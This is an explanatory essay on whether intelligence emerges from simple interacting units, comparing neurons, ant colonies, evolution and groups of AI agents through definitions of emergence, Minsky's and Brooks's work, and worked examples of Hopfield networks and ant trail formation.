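# Does intelligence emerge from simple units? The analogy between brains, evolution and groups of AI agents

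## What does it mean for intelligence to emerge from simple units?

A neuron receives signals from other cells and, when those signals are strong enough, sends out a pulse of its own. No single neuron can recognise a face, but a brain made of billions of them recognises a familiar one in a fraction of a second. Ant colonies and evolving species also do things that none of their parts can do. Many scientists and philosophers conclude that intelligence is something simple parts do together, and some now expect groups of AI programs to become intelligent in the same way. This step from parts to whole is usually called emergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* defines an emergent thing, in a general sense, as one that depends on its parts yet has some autonomy from them. This definition is broad, and people who argue about brains, colonies and AI often interpret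 it differently.

The modern form of the idea dates from the 1940s, when McCulloch and Pitts's *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943) showed that networks of idealised neurons, each of which either fires or stays silent, can carry out logical operations. Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972), the classic text among physicists, accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. One of its examples was superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, which physicists took thirty years to explain after they had all the laws they needed. The artificial life movement of the 1980s turned the idea into a research programme. Christopher Langton, who organised its first workshop at Los Alamos in 1987, recalled in Edge's *A Dynamical Pattern*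 that the most interesting models there all had many simple things interacting, with complexity appearing only in what they did together. Traditional AI, by contrast, mostly relied on a central controller with access to the state of the whole system, as Bedau points out in *Artificial life* (2003).

### Units and collectives

A unit is one of the parts whose interactions produce the behaviour of the whole, such as a neuron, an ant, an organism or an AI agent. A collective is a set of interacting units considered as one system. Both terms are relative, since a bird is a unit of its flock and also a collective of cells. A collective's interaction structure specifies which units affect which others, through what channel and by what rule.

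Craig Reynolds's simulated birds, called boids, illustrate these terms. The philosopher Mark Bedau describes them in *Emergent Models of Supple Dynamics in Life and Mind* (1997). The boids that affect a given boid are those near it, the channel is their position and motion, and the rule is to keep a minimum distance from them, match their speed and direction, and steer towards their centre. Nothing in the program describes a flock, and no boid has information about the flock as a whole. Yet the boids form a flock, which splits around a column and merges again behind it. Bedau contrasts this with the space battles in the *Star Wars* films, for which programmers positioned each ship in each frame and could take every other ship in the fleet into account.

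A unit is simple if it cannot do alone what people credit the whole with doing, and if its response to its inputs can be described briefly. A boid meets both conditions, and so does McCulloch and Pitts's idealised neuron, which fires when enough of its excitatory inputs and none of its inhibitory inputs are active.

As a worked example, McCulloch and Pitts designed a small net that reproduces an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it touches for longer. The net's "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one time step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and was silent two steps earlier. Its "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the previous two steps. The illusion comes from how the neurons are wired together, and the same kind of neuron would do something else in another net.

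They also proved that for any pattern of activity in a net, except total inactivity, one can add a single neuron that fires exactly when that pattern occurs. In principle, one cell could fire for one particular face and for nothing else. This complicates the contrast between neuron and brain only slightly, because the cell could not recognise the face without the net that sends it signals.

The comparison also includes evolution by natural selection, in which heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. Selection acts on variation that arises by mutation, and nobody directs the process.

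An artificial neural network is a program made of many small numerical units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the network's outputs match a set of examples or score well on some measure.

An AI agent is a language model (a large neural network trained to predict text) that runs in a loop. At each step, it receives information about its situation, acts through software tools and receives the result. The software around the model, called a harness, determines what information the model receives, how it uses tools and what it retains between steps (NVIDIA, 2026).

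An AI agent can be a unit in a group, but it is hardly a simple one. A language model can write an essay or repair a program on its own, and its responses to inputs cannot be described briefly. Anyone who draws conclusions about groups of agents from groups of neurons needs some reason to think that this difference between the units does not matter.

### Weak and strong emergence

Coarse-graining means replacing many details of a system's units with a few variables that still predict what the system does. Engineers, for example, predict the flow of water in a pipe from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without tracking each molecule. The average telephone number in a city also summarises many details, but it is not a coarse-graining in this sense because it predicts nothing. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) treats a coarse-graining that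 shortens the description and keeps its predictive power as the minimum sign of any kind of emergence. A sudden jump in behaviour is not necessary. Whether the coarse variables also have causal power of their own, which some researchers try to measure, is a separate question.

Weak emergence adds the condition that a property of the whole follows from the units and their interactions, but that in practice one can derive it only by simulating them. Simulating them means applying the rule to every unit, step after step, and looking at the outcome. Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) gives this definition, and its first example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. The game runs on a grid of cells, each of which is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. Its only rules are that a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours were alive at the previous step, and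 that a living cell survives if two or three were.

Some patterns on this grid are easy to predict. The glider, a group of five living cells, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal, so its position after a million steps is easy to calculate. The R pentomino also has five cells and looks no more complicated, but it grows irregularly and emits gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it. It settles into a stable state after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

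A system that has to be simulated can still follow simple laws at the higher level. In the Game of Life, most random starting grids soon produce a glider, and people can estimate the probability of this by running enough of them. The resulting law is coarse-grained because it makes a prediction without mentioning any particular cell. But people find it by watching simulations, much as they would find a law of nature by observation.

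Philosophers disagree about whether the need to simulate is a fact about the system or about the people who study it. Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), takes the second view. He calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. A glider meets this definition, though a lone glider fails Bedau's test. Bedau insists that the need to simulate is formal, because even an ideal calculator vastly faster than any human would still have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* records the objection that a definition based on what one can derive must be about knowledge. The disagreement matters little for the origin of intelligence, because on either account the units, their rule and the conditions they meet determine everything the collective does.

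A strongly emergent property, by contrast, cannot be deduced even in principle from facts about the units and their interactions. Chalmers thinks the only clear case is consciousness, by which he means that there is something it feels like to be a certain system. He gives two reasons. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could still not deduce what it is like to see red. And a world physically identical to ours but without any experience seems logically coherent. If he is right, physics needs additional laws that connect brain states with experiences. Chalmers still thinks that brains give rise to consciousness, and he expects that a duplicate of someone's brain state would have the same experience.

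Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". He also notes that its recent defenders kept citing the same papers by Polanyi and Sperry, which were then about twenty-five years old. This suggests that the idea has not been very useful in science.

Nearly everyone who argues from brains or colonies to AI claims only weak emergence. Even Chalmers puts evolution and networks of simple threshold units among the cases where the high-level behaviour is deducible, perhaps with great difficulty, from the low-level facts. This makes the claim respectable but rather modest, because weak emergence is very common in complex systems, including ones that aren't intelligent, such as the debris of the R pentomino. Someone who holds that intelligence emerges weakly from neurons is committed to the view that brains contain no extra ingredient, but that view doesn't explain which arrangements of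 units are intelligent or how to find one.

### Where the order comes from

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of emergence. Knowledge-out emergence is order that arises from simple interactions among simple parts. Their example is quartz, a crystal of silicon and oxygen that produces a voltage under pressure. No single atom can do this, and nobody designed or selected the crystal for it. The property appears when enough atoms bond under the right conditions. Knowledge-in emergence is order that arises because learning or selection has built information from an environment into the system. In a brain, for example, evolution shaped the general plan, and experience keeps adjusting individual connections.

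To make quartz, a builder would need to know only the ingredients and the conditions, and one silicon atom will do as well as another. A builder who had a parts list for a brain and a rule for each neuron would still need to know how strong the connections between neurons should be. If someone shuffled those strengths at random, the brain would have as many neurons as before, each just as simple, but it would no longer recognise anyone.

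Anderson accepted that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity appears in simple physical systems and how it appears in biological and cultural ones, although he is often cited in support of the idea that large numbers of simple things become intelligent. He also treated DNA as a separate stage beyond the crystal, because its structure is regular but contains elements that vary from place to place, which lets it carry information.

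Chalmers made a related point in a 1990 note. The circuits that run a COBOL program are simple, yet it seems wrong to call the program's behaviour emergent, because all the complexity is in the arrangement, which a programmer supplied. He therefore proposed to keep the word for cases in which simple mechanisms combine in simple ways, and accepted that this would exclude many biological systems. Krakauer and colleagues use the word more broadly, but they too hesitate when training has in effect programmed the behaviour. In such cases they want evidence from inside the system, above all evidence that it has formed coarse-grained variables of its own and uses them.

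The distinction is about history, so a short rule is not enough to classify a case. Krakauer and colleagues put flocking and the chemical trails of insects on the knowledge-in side because evolution produced the birds and insects that follow the rules, even though a few lines of code can imitate a flock. The examples that anyone would call intelligent are also on that side, since a long process of learning or selection came first. The popular version of the argument, that simple parts in large numbers are enough, gets much of its appeal from crystals and the Game of Life, which are on the other side.

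### Three meanings of "intelligence"

People can agree on all of this and still talk past each other, because "intelligence" has at least three meanings in this debate.

In one sense, intelligence means success at many tasks. Legg and Hutter reviewed dozens of definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition doesn't depend on how the agent achieves its goals.

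Intelligence can also mean learning new tasks efficiently. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) treats skill as a product of intelligence. If two systems start with similar knowledge and have similar experience, the more intelligent one turns these into skill more efficiently. Chollet compares systems this way because unlimited built-in knowledge or practice can make a system very good at any number of tasks even if it can hardly generalise. Krakauer and colleagues, who grant language models at most emergent capability, similarly argue that a gifted mathematician is unlike a warehouse of calculators because the mathematician does more with less, by carrying a few ideas over from one problem to another.

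The two camps disagree about whether efficiency belongs in the definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter call it "either superfluous, or wrong" to include limits on resources, so for them a system that reached all its goals by brute force would be highly intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue with almost the same title as Chollet's paper, takes a middle position. It argues that efficient learning is surely a manifestation of intelligence, but that the everyday notion of intelligence probably does not reduce to it.

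AI systems have recently done well on tests of the second kind of intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced unfamiliar interactive environments in which a system has to work out the goal for itself and is scored on how efficiently it acts compared with people. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes (2026) reported that the same model reached 99.9% with a different set-up. NVIDIA had already raised another model's score, that of Claude Opus 5, from 30% to 100% by building a more elaborate agent system around it. The test therefore measures the efficiency of the model and its software together, so even with a single agent, we need some care in saying what exactly is intelligent.

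The third meaning is having a mind, which includes at least having experiences. Neither success at many tasks nor fast learning establishes that a system has a mind. The choice between weak and strong emergence makes a large difference only for this meaning. A person could accept that enough simple units in the right arrangement will do whatever a human being can do, and still agree with Chalmers that even a complete description of the units and their arrangement would not let anyone deduce what it is like to be that human being.

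## How is the argument from brains, evolution and insect colonies made?

People who argue from brains, ant colonies and evolution to AI usually make one of three arguments, often switching between them without noticing. The existence proof is that brains are intelligent and their parts are not, so intelligence does not need intelligent parts. The analogy is that ant colonies and groups of AI agents resemble brains in the ways that make brains intelligent. The extrapolation is that past leaps in intelligence came from new social units, so the next leap will too. Li, Ren and Lu (2026), in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, put neurons, foraging ants and artificial networks together in one sentence, under a heading that calls the emergence of intelligence "an interdisciplinary consensus". There is something like a consensus on the existence proof, but the analogy and the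 extrapolation need much more evidence.

### The existence proof

1. Human brains are intelligent.
2. A brain consists of cells, and no single cell in it is intelligent.
3. So an intelligent thing can consist entirely of parts that are not intelligent.

If the first two statements are true, the third must be too. Someone could reject this conclusion by holding that an immaterial soul does part of the thinking, but few scientists would. The argument refutes the common objection to AI that a computer cannot be intelligent because its parts only switch on and off, since nobody would accept the same reasoning about neurons.

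Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the prologue, he proposes that "you can build a mind from many little parts, each mindless by itself". He calls these parts agents, but they are tiny processes inside one mind and have little in common with today's AI agents.

His example, in *The World of Blocks*, is a child building a tower. An agent named Builder is in charge but does no physical work. It turns on Begin, which chooses a place for the tower, and then Add, which adds one block at a time until End detects that the tower is high enough. Add relies on Find to locate a free block, and on Get and Put to handle it. Get uses Move to bring the hand to the block and Grasp to close the fingers around it. Put uses Move to carry the block to the top of the tower. Agents further down control individual muscles,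 and no agent could build a tower alone.

Minsky insists on checking at every step that no agent is itself intelligent. Otherwise the theory would be like the nineteenth-century chess machine that had a person hidden inside. If an agent has to do anything complicated, the theorist must replace it with a group of simpler ones. This can take a lot of work for an agent like Find, which must recognise blocks in any light, even when they are half hidden, and must not pick one that is holding up the tower. Minsky admitted that this would require theories of what it means to understand something and of how a machine could have a goal. He knew the difficulty from the several years he and his colleague Seymour Papert had spent on a robot that built with children's blocks, for which they and their students wrote hundreds of small programs. Builder is therefore a sketch of what an explanation of intelligence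 would look like, with some of the hardest parts still missing.

Someone watching Builder from outside would think it knew how to build towers, but inside there are only switches that turn one another on and off. Minsky uses "agency" for Builder as seen from outside, together with everything it sets in motion, and "agent" for the switch alone. The skill is in how the agents connect, and in *Components and Connections* he points out that nobody could predict what Builder does from a list of its agents without knowing which ones work for which. His thesis in the *Prologue* also includes the condition that agents produce intelligence only when they join "in certain very special ways".

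People who repeat the argument often leave out the condition that the parts must be arranged in the right way, and claim that large numbers are enough. The existence proof establishes only that some arrangement of simple parts is intelligent. If large numbers were enough, most large arrangements would be intelligent, and they aren't. A litre of air has more than 10²² molecules, far more than the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain, and each molecule collides with others billions of times a second, but the air is not intelligent. Large numbers alone therefore cannot produce intelligence, although they may matter a lot once the arrangement is right.

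Units that normally work well together can still fail badly. Army ants follow chemical trails, which usually keep the column together. Nautilus recounts a case from a 1944 paper by the biologist T. C. Schneirla, in which the leading ants came across their own trail and followed it around a tree. More and more ants joined in and made the problem worse by reinforcing the trail. They circled for days in pouring rain until they began to die of exhaustion.

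The existence proof is almost irrelevant to groups of AI agents. The agents are not simple units, and people want to know whether a group can do more than its members, which the fact that neurons are unintelligent doesn't help answer.

### Building from the bottom up

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, tried to turn the existence proof into an engineering method. Most robots of the time converted sensor readings into a model of the world, used the model to make a plan, and then moved. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks described robots built in layers, each of which linked sensors to motors and could work without the layers above it. In one robot, the lowest layer used sonar to avoid objects, stopping the robot if something was directly ahead and steering it away from anything near. A second layer made the robot wander by choosing a new random direction about every ten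 seconds, and a third looked for distant places and steered the robot toward them.

A higher layer could override some of the signals in a lower one, but the lower layer kept running. If a person stepped into the robot's path, the lowest layer steered around them and the third layer corrected the course afterwards. No part of the robot had a plan for getting past people. Brooks concluded that such a robot has no central control, though an observer may see one in it.

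Each layer was a network of small machines that had a few internal states and sent numbers along fixed wires, so the machines were simple units. Brooks said he had rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit goals, but that a robot could still contain "partial models of the world". He was replying to critics who thought he opposed any internal picture of the world. Jordanous's later history, also called *Intelligence without Representation* (2020), quotes the reply.

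Brooks also argued from evolution. Life took about three billion years to produce insects, whereas writing is only about five thousand years old. He inferred that moving about and sensing the world are the hard part, and that reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can do both. This inference is weak because natural selection favours whatever helps at the time, so reasoning may have appeared late because it was rarely useful or because it was hard to evolve. AI has since developed in almost the opposite order, since language models learned to write essays and prove theorems without ever having moved through the physical world.

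Brooks's robots fell short of what his theory had led people to expect. Herbert, which roamed his laboratory collecting drink cans, seems never to have completed a collection without a mistake, and by the late 1990s no robot with the same architecture had done better. One suspected reason was that the higher layers interfered with the inner workings of the lower ones, so engineers could not design or change them separately. Brooks had shown that a skilled engineer can arrange simple units to produce something like the competence of an insect, but he had not found a way to keep adding layers until the robot could reason.

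Langton's essay *Artificial Life* sets out a more general programme. It starts from the observation that it is very hard to work backwards from complex behaviour to the rules that generate it, but easy to write simple rules and run them. Langton therefore proposed that researchers study what collections of simple components do and compare the results with living things.

One of his examples is the self-reproducing machine of the mathematician John von Neumann, which exists only as a pattern on a grid of cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and all cells follow the same rules. The pattern contains a description of the machine and uses it twice, first as instructions for building a new machine and then as data to copy into it. Biologists later found that living cells use DNA in both ways. This was a success for the bottom-up approach, because von Neumann had worked out something true about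 life without studying its chemistry.

But von Neumann had to supply the starting pattern. The cells and their rules would not produce that behaviour from a random start, so the example has the same gap as Builder. Langton saw that there is no general way, short of trial and error, to find the rules that produce a desired behaviour. Showing that simple rules can generate a behaviour also doesn't show that nature uses such rules. Langton called it only an "exciting possibility" that much of the complexity in nature has simple generators. He also warned that people have long explained nature by their latest technology, from clockwork to computers, without producing satisfactory accounts of life or intelligence. That warning probably applies to modelling intelligence on groups of AI agents too.

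### The analogy

1. Brains are intelligent because they have certain features.
2. Ant colonies and groups of AI agents have the same features.
3. So ant colonies and groups of AI agents are probably intelligent, or can become so.

The biologist Deborah Gordon makes the usual comparison in Stanford's *Where ant colonies keep their brains*. No neuron or ant tells the others what to do. The World Economic Forum's *Your brain has more in common with an ant colony* (2019) adds that neurons and ants interact through simple chemical signals. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was more cautious in 2005. She looked for principles that ant colonies share with the immune system and offered them as inspiration for designing AI.

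These comparisons are accurate enough, but a shared feature supports the conclusion only if it helps to make brains intelligent. Lacking a central controller isn't enough to produce intelligence, since the air in a room lacks one too. Brooks told a story about the mistake of copying the wrong features. Engineers trying to build a flying machine in the 1890s travel through time and spend a few hours in the cabin of a Boeing 747. They return certain that flight is possible and start work on reclining seats and double-paned windows. Brooks aimed the story at his colleagues in AI, but it applies to anyone who knows that something can be done and has seen only part of the machine that does it.

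Nobody has a complete list of the features that make brains intelligent, but five are worth checking because there is evidence on each and they plausibly affect what a collective can do. They are the simplicity of the units, the structure of their interactions, the source of the organisation, shared interests, and feedback from success.

AI groups differ from colonies most obviously in their units. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates research on swarms of many simple agents, a tradition it traces to Brooks, from research on a few complex agents that have beliefs and intentions. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) similarly contrasts biological collectives, whose members respond to a narrow range of stimuli, with language agents, which can understand a task and reason about it.

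*Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) extends Langton's programme to groups of AI agents and accepts that each agent is complex. It argues that a living cell is enormously complex too, yet the behaviour of the whole organism depends mainly on the pattern of interaction between cells. This is a good reply if a few variables are enough to predict how an agent responds to its neighbours. That is far from obvious for an agent that can read any text, write almost anything back and, as the paper stresses, may decline to respond at all. Complex units could make a group more capable than any colony, but that capability may then come mostly from the individual members, in which case the comparison with ants explains little.

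Minsky's point about Builder applies to the interaction structure of every collective. Neurons affect one another through connections of different strengths, and ants through chemical trails that any passing ant can detect. AI agents mostly exchange messages in natural language, either directly, through a central agent, or both. These messages can convey a whole plan, which a chemical trail cannot, but they can also convey a mistake along with a persuasive argument for it.

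Similar-looking behaviour can also have different origins. Li and colleagues, despite their talk of a consensus, distinguish three sources of intelligence. Ant colonies organise themselves, language models gain abilities when they become large enough, and engineers design and optimise other systems from the top down. In all three cases, small systems may lack an ability that large ones have, so an observer who looked only at size and performance could not tell the three sources apart. In *Hierarchies*, Minsky warned against taking the comparison between his agents and human supervisors too far. His agent Builder does not assign jobs, because the wiring has already settled which agent does what, and it cannot plan ahead or deal with accidents. A language model in charge of other language models can do all three, so the group's success may come from that model's abilities and from the person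 who wrote its instructions.

A collective also needs a way to deal with conflict, though it needs this less when its members have interests in common. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, and most can pass them on only if the body reproduces. Worker ants are close relatives who mostly leave reproduction to the queen. AI agents that work for different users, or that earn rewards for their individual results, have no such common interest. Copies of one model working on a single task might be closer to the cells.

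Feedback from success means that the results of a collective's actions change its units or the connections between them. Learning does this in a brain. The circling ants had the wrong kind of feedback, because their trail grew stronger whenever ants walked along it, whether or not it led anywhere. Tomer Czaczkes, a biologist whom Nautilus interviewed, found that negative feedback balances positive feedback in the black garden ant and lets the colony adapt quickly. A group of AI agents may finish a task and disband without its members changing, unless the software saves what worked and uses it next time.

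A group of AI agents could match brains on all five counts and still lack something important that nobody has thought of, so the analogy can make its conclusion likely but never certain. Poor matches are a more serious problem, because they mean that any intelligence the group has needs a different explanation from the one that works for brains, though they don't prove that the group is unintelligent.

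### The extrapolation

1. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units, and not from better individual brains.
2. AI will develop in the same way.
3. So the next leap will come from societies of people and AI agents, and not from a single machine.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) state the argument most clearly, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They expect an explosion that is "plural, social" and closely entangled with people, and reject the familiar picture of one artificial mind that improves itself until it far exceeds humanity. They cite the major transitions of biological evolution, in which separate organisms became parts of larger ones, and three other cases. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language then allowed knowledge to build up over generations. Finally, writing, law and bureaucracy placed knowledge in institutions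 that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, and Evans and colleagues conclude that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

They expect AI to continue the sequence. An agent with a hard problem could make copies of itself, give each a part of the problem and combine the answers, and a copy that got stuck could do the same. They imagine billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents. If this is right, builders should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom, for example, works because everyone knows what a judge or a jury does, whoever fills the role. Six months later, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, again presented the next intelligence explosion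 as a continuation of earlier social transitions.

This argument can withstand the objection that AI agents are not simple units better than the comparison with neurons can, because speakers and scribes are already intelligent on their own. But three cases and a few biological transitions are a small sample, and the three cases are not independent, since writing depends on language and language arose in a primate lineage that already lived in groups.

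The primate case may count against the first premise. It rests on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's finding that primate species living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, relative to the rest. Group living may well have driven this change, but it was a change in individual brains, and Evans and colleagues say such leaps did not happen that way. Writing and bureaucracy fit the premise much better, because human brains can hardly have changed much in a few thousand years.

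This also suggests why the pattern might not continue. For most of history people could not quickly improve individual brains, so they could make fast progress only by organising better. AI developers, however, can train a larger or better model in months. Evans and colleagues respond that language models learn from the written record of human social life, and that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, produce something like an internal debate. Both points could be true even if a society of separate agents is not the best way to improve AI. A single model that has absorbed the knowledge of millions of people and can produce this kind of debate internally looks rather like the better individual that the extrapolation rules out.

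Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, treats better coordination between agents as one of four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside larger models with more data, new kinds of technology, and AI that improves itself. On this view, societies of agents could matter a great deal without being the main source of the next major advance. The futurist Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is more sceptical. He accepts that many agents in parallel solve problems faster, but argues that they do much less to help AI solve harder problems, and that the gains shrink quickly as the number of agents grows. He concedes that there is less experimental data than he would like. Many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

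## What can simple units do together, and how?

Minsky's Builder was only a sketch, but for a few narrower tasks scientists can describe the whole mechanism, from the rule each unit follows to what the collective does. Three of the best-understood cases are a network that restores damaged patterns, ants that converge on the shorter of two paths, and insect colonies that choose a new nest.

### A network that restores damaged patterns

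Computers usually find a stored item by its address, but people can often recall a whole item from a part of it. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether a large number of simple neurons could do this without complicated circuitry. In his example, a good memory should produce the full reference for a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier from "& Wannier, (1941)", and an ideal one would do so even if the name were misspelled "Vannier".

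A Hopfield network has N units, each of which is either firing (+1) or silent (−1). This is the notation of Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*; Hopfield himself used 1 and 0. Every pair of units has a connection with a weight, which can be positive or negative. At each step, one unit, picked at random, adds up the states of all the others, each multiplied by the weight of its connection:

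$$h_i = \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the state of unit j and $J_{ij}$ is the weight between units i and j. The units only follow an update rule, in which unit i switches to +1 if the sum is positive, switches to −1 if it is negative, and keeps its state if it is zero.

The weights come from a separate storage rule:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu} \xi_i^{\mu}\, \xi_j^{\mu}$$

Here $\xi_i^{\mu}$ is the value of unit i in stored pattern μ. For each pattern, the rule adds 1/N to the weight between two units if they have the same value and subtracts 1/N if they have opposite values. The rule is a simple version of the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that connections between real neurons grow stronger when the neurons are active together.

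Suppose six units store the single pattern (+,+,+,−,−,−). The weight between two units in the same half of the pattern is +1/6, and the weight between two units in different halves is −1/6. Flipping the first unit puts the network in the state (−,+,+,−,−,−). When this unit's turn comes, units 2 and 3 each contribute +1/6, because the weight and the state are both positive. Units 4, 5 and 6 also contribute +1/6 each, because the weight and the state are both negative. The sum is +5/6, so the first unit flips back. Each of the other five units receives an input of size 3/6 whose sign matches its current state, so none of them changes, even if its turn comes first.

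The network also recovers the pattern when two units are wrong. With three wrong, the outcome depends on which unit updates first. With four or more wrong, the network ends in the mirror image (−,−,−,+,+,+), which is as stable as the original because the weights depend only on which units have the same sign.

To show that the network always settles, Hopfield borrowed the concept of energy from physics:

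$$E = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, x_i\, x_j$$

A pair of units fits its weight if the two states are equal when the weight is positive, or opposite when it is negative. Pairs that fit lower the energy, and pairs that don't fit raise it. In the stored pattern all 15 pairs fit, so the energy is −15/6, or −2.5. When the first unit is wrong, its five pairs don't fit and the other ten do, so the energy is −5/6, or about −0.83. Correcting this unit therefore lowers the energy from about −0.83 to −2.5.

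The same thing happens in any Hopfield network. When a unit updates, only the pairs that include it can change, and together they contribute $-x_i h_i$ to the energy. If the unit's state has the opposite sign to its input, this contribution is positive, and flipping the unit makes it negative. If the signs already match, the unit keeps its state. Every flip therefore lowers the energy. Since a network of N units has only $2^N$ possible states, it must eventually reach one where no single flip would lower the energy further, and it stays there.

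This proof needs two conditions. The weights must be symmetric, meaning that the weight from unit i to unit j equals the weight from j to i. If one unit copies a second unit while the second does the opposite of the first, the two will cycle through their states forever. The units must also update one at a time. If two units with a positive weight between them start in opposite states and update together, they will swap states at every step and never settle.

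Real neurons don't satisfy the symmetry condition, since many connections run only one way. Hopfield therefore tested networks in which each pair of units had a weight in only one direction. They made more errors but still had stable memories. He also found that performance declined gradually as connections failed. These results are encouraging for applying the model to brains, but they come from simulations and the proof doesn't cover them.

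The network can hold only a limited number of patterns because their weights are added together, so each pattern disturbs the recall of the others. Yampolskaya and Mehta describe this in terms of signal and noise. When the network is in a stored pattern, that pattern pushes every unit towards its correct value with strength 1 (the signal), and the other patterns add a random push of typical size $\sqrt{P/N}$ (the noise), where P is the number of patterns and N the number of units. With 1,000 units and 10 patterns, the random push is about 0.1 and almost never flips a unit. With 200 patterns it is about 0.45, which flips roughly one unit in eighty in the first round, and each error makes further errors more likely.

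Hopfield estimated from simulations that recall becomes poor beyond about 0.15 patterns per unit. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated a limit of 0.138 patterns per unit for very large networks storing random patterns. For 1,000 units, that is 138 patterns. At the limit, about 1.5% of the units in a recalled pattern are wrong, and beyond it recall breaks down abruptly. Other researchers had proved that perfect recall requires fewer than N/(2 ln N) patterns, where N is the number of units, or about 72 for the same network. Later versions of the network with a different update rule can store far more.

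Even well below the limit, the network sometimes settles into a state that nobody stored. Hopfield stored five patterns in networks of 30 units and started the networks from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, 5% ended very close to a stored pattern, and about 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Many such false memories are mixtures of three stored patterns, in which each unit takes the value it has in at least two of the three.

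Hopfield wrote that useful computational properties "spontaneously arise" in such a network. This is a fair description of error correction, since no unit has a rule for correcting errors and no part of the network compares the current state with a stored copy. It would be misleading for the memories themselves, because the storage rule put them there. Hopfield assumed that the weights came from earlier experience or from inheritance. He also ran networks with random weights, and these usually settled too. In one such network, 50 runs from different starting points all ended in one of two or three states, which were as stable as memories although nothing had been stored.

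The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), written when Hopfield shared the prize, points out that the equations for the units' inputs and for the energy were already familiar from magnetic materials. An even simpler comparison is therefore a piece of iron whose atoms all tend to align, which is in effect a Hopfield network with a single, uniform pattern. Since iron also tends to settle, that tendency is knowledge-out emergence, while what makes the network useful as a memory is knowledge-in. The same mathematics also describes other systems whose connections were shaped by their history, such as the gene networks that keep a cell the same type.

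### Ants on a bridge

Argentine ants leave a chemical called a pheromone on the ground as they walk, and tend to turn towards places with more of it. In experiments in the 1980s, Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and their colleagues gave colonies a bridge that split into two branches and then rejoined. When the branches were equally long, about half the ants took each branch at first. After a while, most of the traffic was on one branch, and which one depended on chance.

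Deneubourg, Aron and Goss (1990), in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*, described the choice with a formula:

$$P_L = \frac{(k+L)^n}{(k+L)^n + (k+R)^n}$$

$P_L$ is the probability that the next ant takes the left branch, and L and R are the numbers of ants that have already crossed on the left and right. The constant k determines how much pheromone must build up before the ants' choices stop being nearly random. The exponent n determines how strongly they favour the branch with more pheromone.

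Suppose that k = 20, n = 2, and 40 ants have crossed on the left branch and 20 on the right. The probability that the next ant goes left is 60² divided by (60² + 40²), or 69%. This is higher than the left branch's 67% share of the crossings so far, so its share will grow on average. If n were 1, the probability would be only 60%, and the left branch's share would tend to shrink. With n = 2, the lead also becomes more secure as traffic builds up. After 400 crossings on the left and 200 on the right, the left branch's share is still 67%, but the probability that the next ant goes left has risen to 78%.

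*Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989) showed that when one branch is shorter, the same rule usually selects it. Ants set out along both branches in equal numbers, but those on the shorter one reach the food first. When they turn back, the only fresh trail at their end of the bridge is the one they have just made. If ten ants have arrived by the short branch and none yet by the long one, an ant starting its return takes the short branch with a probability of 30² divided by (30² + 20²), which is again 69%. If it does, it adds more pheromone there, making later ants more likely to choose that branch too. No ant measures either branch or needs to have walked both.

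The rule can also lock the colony into a bad choice. Goss and colleagues first gave ants only a long path and added a shorter one after the trail was established. In most trials, the majority of the ants kept to the long path. Under the formula, after 200 crossings on the long branch and none on the new one, the probability that an ant tries the new branch is 20² divided by (220² + 20²), which is less than 1%. The ants on the long path also keep renewing its trail as it evaporates. So the colony finds the shorter path only if both are available while the trail is still faint. The same kind of feedback kept the army ants circling a tree until they died.

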